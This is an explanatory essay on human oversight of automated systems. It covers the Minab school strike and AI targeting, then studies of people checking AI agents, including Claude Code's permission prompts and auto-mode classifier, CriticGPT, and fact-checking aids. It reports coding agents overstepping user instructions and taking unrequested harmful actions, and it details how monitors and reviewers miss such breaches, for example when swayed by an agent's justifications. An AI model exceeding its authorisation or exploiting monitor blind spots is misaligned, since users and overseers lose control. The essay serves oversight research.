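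The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst flagged the change, but nobody corrected the entry.

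Old images are only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and probably showed it. Someone still had to compare them with older images to see what had changed.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers had also seen more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed checking again. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the software that staff used to develop targets. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", because they wanted targets ready for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their accounts.

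If the accounts are true, the commanders overrode a correct alert, but it may still have been a poor one. The law professor Adil Haque, quoted in Common Dreams, called the decision "inexcusable" and noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If most of the list carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to decide which buildings to check first. A warning that an entry is old is also much easier to dismiss than a warning that the building now has a playground.

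The clearest breach of the law is probably a failure to take precautions. Just Security doubts that anyone did "everything feasible" to verify the target, a fixed building whose change of use was visible in public satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion within two weeks of the strike. Hitting a civilian building also violates the rule of distinction on its face, though the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. A war crime would normally require intent, and no evidence has emerged that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school.

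### Whether AI contributed

Maven was in use from the start of the campaign. The Washington Post reports that it suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to The Decoder, the combined system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown publicly that the school was one of them.

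Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets rather than known, fixed ones. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post much the same, and said they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with those on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on a group of civilians in Kabul in 2021. Such mistakes also happened before AI target lists existed, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map.

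These accounts make it very likely that people created the error, but AI may still have passed it on. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former official who said that planners can generate target lists from the database inside Maven, including with tools such as Claude. An entry in that database may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. Software could have taken a wrong entry, given it a high priority and shown it to a commander. Just Security warns that this would make an old mistake look as if analysis supported it. Officials have said that an AI error is unlikely, but that does not settle whether AI put the school on that day's target list.

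### Why both sides cite Minab

People who favour more AI can point out that the correct information existed in several places. An analyst had recorded it, satellite images showed it, and Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The military lacked a system to compare these sources with the target database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic checks against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

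Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a Bloomberg report from September 2026, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official database. The changes took less than seven months, which suggests that something similar was feasible before the war and lends some support to Margulies's argument.

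Image recognition alone may not be enough. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, and the Pentagon has published no newer ones. But a check of this kind only needs to flag a fence, an entrance or a web listing that doesn't fit the label, which doesn't require recognising a school reliably.

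Critics of AI can point to the pace of the campaign. Three people familiar with military vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the operation's speed and scale. Planners had also added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first Maven project, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine output and cutting human review short. Elsewhere he said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence, and that the military had let targeting decline as a career for two decades.

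Speed explains only part of the failure. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, when nobody was in a hurry, so the rush at the start of the war can at most explain why nobody caught the mistake at the last opportunity. The pressure to begin also did not come only from software, since commanders reportedly wanted their lists ready for the opening strikes.

Staffing mattered too. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack. Officials already knew the lists were out of date. If a school is missing from a no-strike list, software that checks targets against that list will fail to flag the school, just as a person would.

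If officers ignored the existing alerts, they might also have ignored alerts from a better detector. The medical evidence suggests making the alert specific and, where a delay does little harm, making it a hard stop. The software could block a fixed building from being sent for approval until an analyst had looked at a recent image and recorded the building's present use. Buildings don't move, so a delay of some hours would often be acceptable, though less so for missile launchers that could fire on the first day. Such a rule could still fail, since staff had repeatedly reviewed the Minab building and approved it each time.

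### The investigation and the missing data

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but kept its findings secret. A preliminary inquiry in March found that American forces were probably responsible. An officer from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation and submitted the findings in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. They also said that, as of early July, Central Command had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such a strike. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace that review.

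Members of Congress have asked for the report repeatedly. Virginia senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter why the school stayed on the list after the 2019 warning and what procedure exists for analysts who doubt a target. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the document until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months.

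The published report might explain what happened at Minab, but one case can't show whether AI raises or lowers compliance overall. Showing that would require data on many targets, including those where no harm resulted.

The most useful evidence about Minab would be the records of how the target moved through the system. They could show whether Maven suggested or ranked the school, who opened the file, which images that person saw and how long the review took. Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office presumably hold these records, and Palantir may be able to reconstruct some of them. The same records could show how many targets carried a warning about old data, how many of those someone rechecked, and how many turned out to be wrong.

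To compare target selection with and without AI, independent reviewers would need a random sample of targets, some suggested by AI and some by analysts alone. Without knowing which were which, they would judge whether each target was lawful on the evidence available at the time, and whether staff had done what was feasible to verify it. The share that passed would show how often staff followed the rules, which casualty counts can't show. The United States and Israel each hold the files needed to review their own strikes this way, but most of those files are secret.

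Armed forces could also learn a good deal about the new checking software in peacetime. They could run it on old target lists whose errors they have since discovered, and count the errors it finds and the false alerts it gives. They could then randomly assign half of the entries in a target database to analysts with the software and half to analysts without it. Verification happens before anyone fires, so this trial would not require experiments on people in combat. It would not show how commanders respond to a warning when they are in a hurry. If CNN's sources are right, that response was the last thing to go wrong before the strike on Minab.

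## AI assistance for people who oversee AI systems

Programmers now check a machine's work many times a day, as an officer does when reviewing a target suggested by Maven, though usually with much less at stake. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are language models that write software and run commands on the user's computer. An agent may have to ask the user for permission before it deletes a folder or uploads a file. The user is then the operator, and the rule may be a company's security policy or that the agent must not go beyond what the user asked for.

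Other overseers rate a model's written answers. AI developers pay them to follow written instructions, such as marking a sentence as inaccurate when reliable sources contradict it. The developers then use the ratings to train and test models, so raters' mistakes can affect how models behave.

In AI-assisted oversight, a second AI tool points out possible problems, but a person still decides. The overseer follows the rule by rejecting whatever breaks it and allowing the rest.

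### Permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Like the override rates in hospitals, these figures are ambiguous, because users may be approving prompts without reading them, or nearly all the proposed actions may be safe.

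To see whether people check permission prompts before approving them, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Developers at work may be more careful because they have their own projects to lose, but the result makes it hard to believe that users approve 97% of prompts because they have checked them.

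About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is close to what Ray and colleagues called for as evidence of alert fatigue, which is a fall in proper responses from an earlier baseline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

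Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this rate is not a pure measure of vigilance. Still, reviewing a plan takes one decision that affects the whole result, while permission prompts can require hundreds of decisions a day, most of them trivial.

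Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate excludes these unreviewed commands, just as override rates exclude infusion pumps that staff run without the drug library.

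### Taking routine approvals away from users

Anthropic introduced a mode in which software answers most of the prompts instead of helping users judge them. The mode became available as a preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became the default on most individual and team plans in August. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into allowed and blocked, decides in the user's place. The user has to step in only if the agent cannot find an acceptable alternative, for example after three blocks in a row. This is no longer decision support, because the user does not make the routine decisions.

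The classifier uses a fast filter that checks each command and leans towards blocking it, followed by a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic does not report how often it blocked safe commands in that experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier, though, on 10,000 real commands from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

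| | Ordinary commands wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage makes the classifier miss more dangerous commands, but it may be worth adding because it greatly reduces false blocks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about 9 of them and some 850 harmless commands, so only 1% of its blocks would be right. Users would probably switch off a classifier that blocked so many harmless commands. With both stages, the classifier would stop about 8 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, so 17% of its blocks would be right.

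In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether a user authorised a deletion takes more judgement than checking whether a command deletes something. Like human reviewers, the classifier has trouble applying standards that require this judgement.

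Testers in the experiment caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 6 of the 116 it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do much better if they saw only a few difficult cases instead of clicking through dozens of prompts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

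Data from real use are consistent with the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions.

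OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its restricted workspace. Users previously made these decisions.

### AI critics and code reviewers

OpenAI had earlier tried to help human reviewers instead of replacing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To create a set of known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

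CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments, which removed false alarms, but they less often added their own and so caught little of what the tool had missed. Similarly, Skitka's training in the flight simulator reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

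OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, reviewers with CriticGPT did not find more bugs than CriticGPT alone.

Later work at OpenAI focused on reducing false alarms. According to its alignment blog, the company trained GPT-5-Codex to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments on code, to save users' attention for critical problems. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that the model reviews every proposed code change inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show that developers like the comments they get, but not whether the model misses bugs. Trębacz also names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

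### Evidence or verdicts for fact-checkers

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, studied which kind of help makes people rely on a tool too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

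The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about, while the majority vote of several human raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared the groups' accuracy on these sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
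| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. Their accuracy rose the most when the AI was right and fell the most when it was wrong, so it did not clearly improve overall. Adding a confidence score did not solve this problem. Showing raters only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because raters still had to reach a conclusion themselves.

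Combined accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and groups of raters who were given quotations decided the rest. It was 89.3% when the raters had no help. But some of the raters given quotations had taken part before. In a later round, combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised raters who had no help, so practice may explain about half of the gain. Jain and colleagues also chose the cutoff between the AI's cases and the raters' using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to make the measured accuracy too high.

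By that later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made raters more accurate, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests a tool on beginners could therefore give it to experienced staff who do better without it.

### Combinations of people and AI

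People who work with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were more likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI and when the task was to create something. They often fell short on decisions, which include most oversight.

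This analysis can count a combination as a loss even when AI advice improved the person's performance. For example, if a person is right 75% of the time, an AI 88% and the two together 82%, the combination is a loss although the person has improved by 7 percentage points. Comparing the combination with the operator alone shows whether advice raises adherence, while an employer deciding whether to keep the operator needs the comparison with the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models.

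Two studies from 2026 used newer models and tasks closer to safety work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing between human and AI answers based on their confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On questions where the AI was unsure, people also saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant.

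The researchers also had the model split questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with detecting deception, because the model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. So a tool can direct an overseer's attention to the wrong problem even if everything it presents is accurate.

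In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Three people judged each item, and the majority answer counted. Some raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For others, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of them.

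| | No help | Three candidate answers | Question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans judged correctly | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With either kind of help, raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose. They also let more unsafe plans through, although they judged safe plans more accurately. For an overseer whose main job is to stop dangerous actions, the additional missed unsafe plans outweigh the better accuracy on safe ones.

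Overall accuracy fell with Sonnet and rose with Gemini on the divided questions because only Gemini was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. The candidate answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong. Sonnet therefore had to be right about 69% of the time to break even, but it was right 65% of the time. On the divided questions, the gain was 11.5 points and the loss was 14.4, so Gemini had to be right about 56% of the time, and it was right about 63% of the time.

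These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the effect. But the pattern matches the results of the DeepMind experiments. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper with two further studies, likewise concludes that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know that an AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

### How many breaches a tool must flag

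Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of an AI system's breaches. With a tool, the reviewer catches 95% of the breaches that the tool flags but only 20% of those it does not flag, because a clean report is reassuring. If the tool flags a share f of the breaches, the reviewer catches

0.95f + 0.20(1 − f) = 0.20 + 0.75f

This exceeds 0.60 only if f is greater than 0.40/0.75, or about 53%.

| Share of breaches the tool flags | Share the reviewer catches |
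|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 72.5% |
| 53% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% |

The threshold depends heavily on how well the reviewer keeps checking cases the tool hasn't flagged. If the reviewer catches 40% of the unflagged breaches instead of 20%, the tool needs to flag only 36% of breaches. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which take up the reviewer's time and may eventually lower the 95% catch rate for flagged breaches.

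A tool that passes this test in the laboratory can fail it in use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the tool flags 80% of breaches that human testers have written, and the reviewer then catches 80% in total, 20 points more than without the tool. But the AI system may commit many of its breaches because it misinterprets the rule, and a tool built on the same model may misinterpret it in the same way. If the tool flags only 45% of the system's own breaches, the reviewer catches about 54% of them and would do better without the tool.

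Shared errors of this kind are likely. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Two copies of one model probably share even more errors, and Trębacz says OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are part of the same model. Checking with a different model should help, but it does not make the errors independent.

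The tool's flags can also make a reviewer miss more breaches if the agent has already used the tool to correct its work. Say the tool flags 80 of 100 breaches and the agent fixes 70 of those. The reviewer receives the other 30, of which the tool flags only 10. With the flags, the reviewer catches 13 or 14 and misses 16 or 17. Without them, the reviewer would catch 18 and miss 12, provided these breaches are no harder than average to spot. Both results are better than the 40 missed breaches with no tool. In this example, the tool is most useful when only the agent sees its output.

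### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from features such as the face, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

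These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

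Knowing about automation bias is unlikely, on its own, to make overseers much better at catching errors. DeepMind's raters read several warnings that the AI fact-checker's output could be misleading, but they still relied on its verdicts too much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, and knowing about automation bias would not have shown them which recommendations were unfair. A provider could give overseers a short lesson on automation bias and claim to have met the awareness requirement in Article 14 without improving their oversight.

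The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" gives regulators grounds to ask for more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how they might check, including by testing empirically whether oversight works. Such tests cost more than a checklist but, unlike a checklist, they can show how many errors an overseer catches. Article 14 also refers to over-reliance on the high-risk system itself. If an employer adds a second AI tool to check a hiring system, the recruiter may rely too much on the checker, and it is less clear that Article 14 covers this.

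### What carries over from medicine, courts and war

Studies of AI oversight found much the same thing about frequent prompts as the medical studies did, so the same remedies probably apply. Developers should ask for fewer approvals, reserve them for decisions that matter and make each one specific.

Hard stops should work better for software agents than for doctors. The Philadelphia alert delayed drugs that patients needed, but a blocked coding agent can often find another way to do the task, and Anthropic says that it usually needs only one retry after a false block. The exception is work where delay is dangerous, such as repairing a hospital's computer system during an outage.

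Evidence on how people resist wrong advice applies less well to overseeing AI systems because a language model, unlike a drug database, can give fluent, persuasive reasons for a bad action. Developers also train models partly on people's approval, which can reward answers that only look right. The errors that remain are disproportionately ones that raters fail to notice. Experiments with randomly planted mistakes may therefore overestimate how well overseers catch errors.

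One precaution is to hide an agent's justification for its actions from whoever checks them. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier because they could sway it toward a wrong decision. It found that including them, along with the results of earlier commands, made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. DeepMind likewise found it safer to show raters quotations than the AI's reasoning. These results don't prove that human reviewers of agents would do better without explanations, but they make the idea worth testing.

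In medicine and at West Point, people who were good at the task were better at resisting bad advice. Overseers lose that protection when they can't do the task themselves. Even by majority vote, the non-specialist raters in Xu and colleagues' study answered 12.5% of a set of expert-level academic questions correctly, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. As models improve, more overseers will be unable to do the tasks they oversee, and they will need evidence that is easier to check than the answer itself, such as a test that code either passes or fails.

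Kentucky's judges may have followed recommendations partly because these protected them from blame. An overseer might likewise approve an action more readily once an AI checker has cleared it, though the studies of AI oversight did not test this. Discrimination is also hard to notice one case at a time, and this problem applies more clearly to AI oversight. If an agent slightly exceeds its permissions in hundreds of sessions, each breach may look harmless to the user who approves it, so someone has to examine the records together.

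The main lesson from war is that several checks add little protection if they all depend on the same source. At Minab, staff who relied on the target database repeated its mistake. An overseer and an AI tool could fail in the same way if both read the agent's summary of its work instead of the files it changed. The volume of activity also matters, because even if auto mode cuts the rate of serious unrequested harm from 6.3% to 2.4%, total harm rises once users run more than about 2.6 times as many sessions.

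Developers, unlike courts and armies, can safely test overseers by planting breaches. They could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a tool, then count how many breaches each group catches, separating those the tool flags from those it misses. That would replace the assumed 60%, 95% and 20% with measured figures. The planted breaches would have to resemble the system's own mistakes, which is not easy. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than the natural ones that reviewers had already found.
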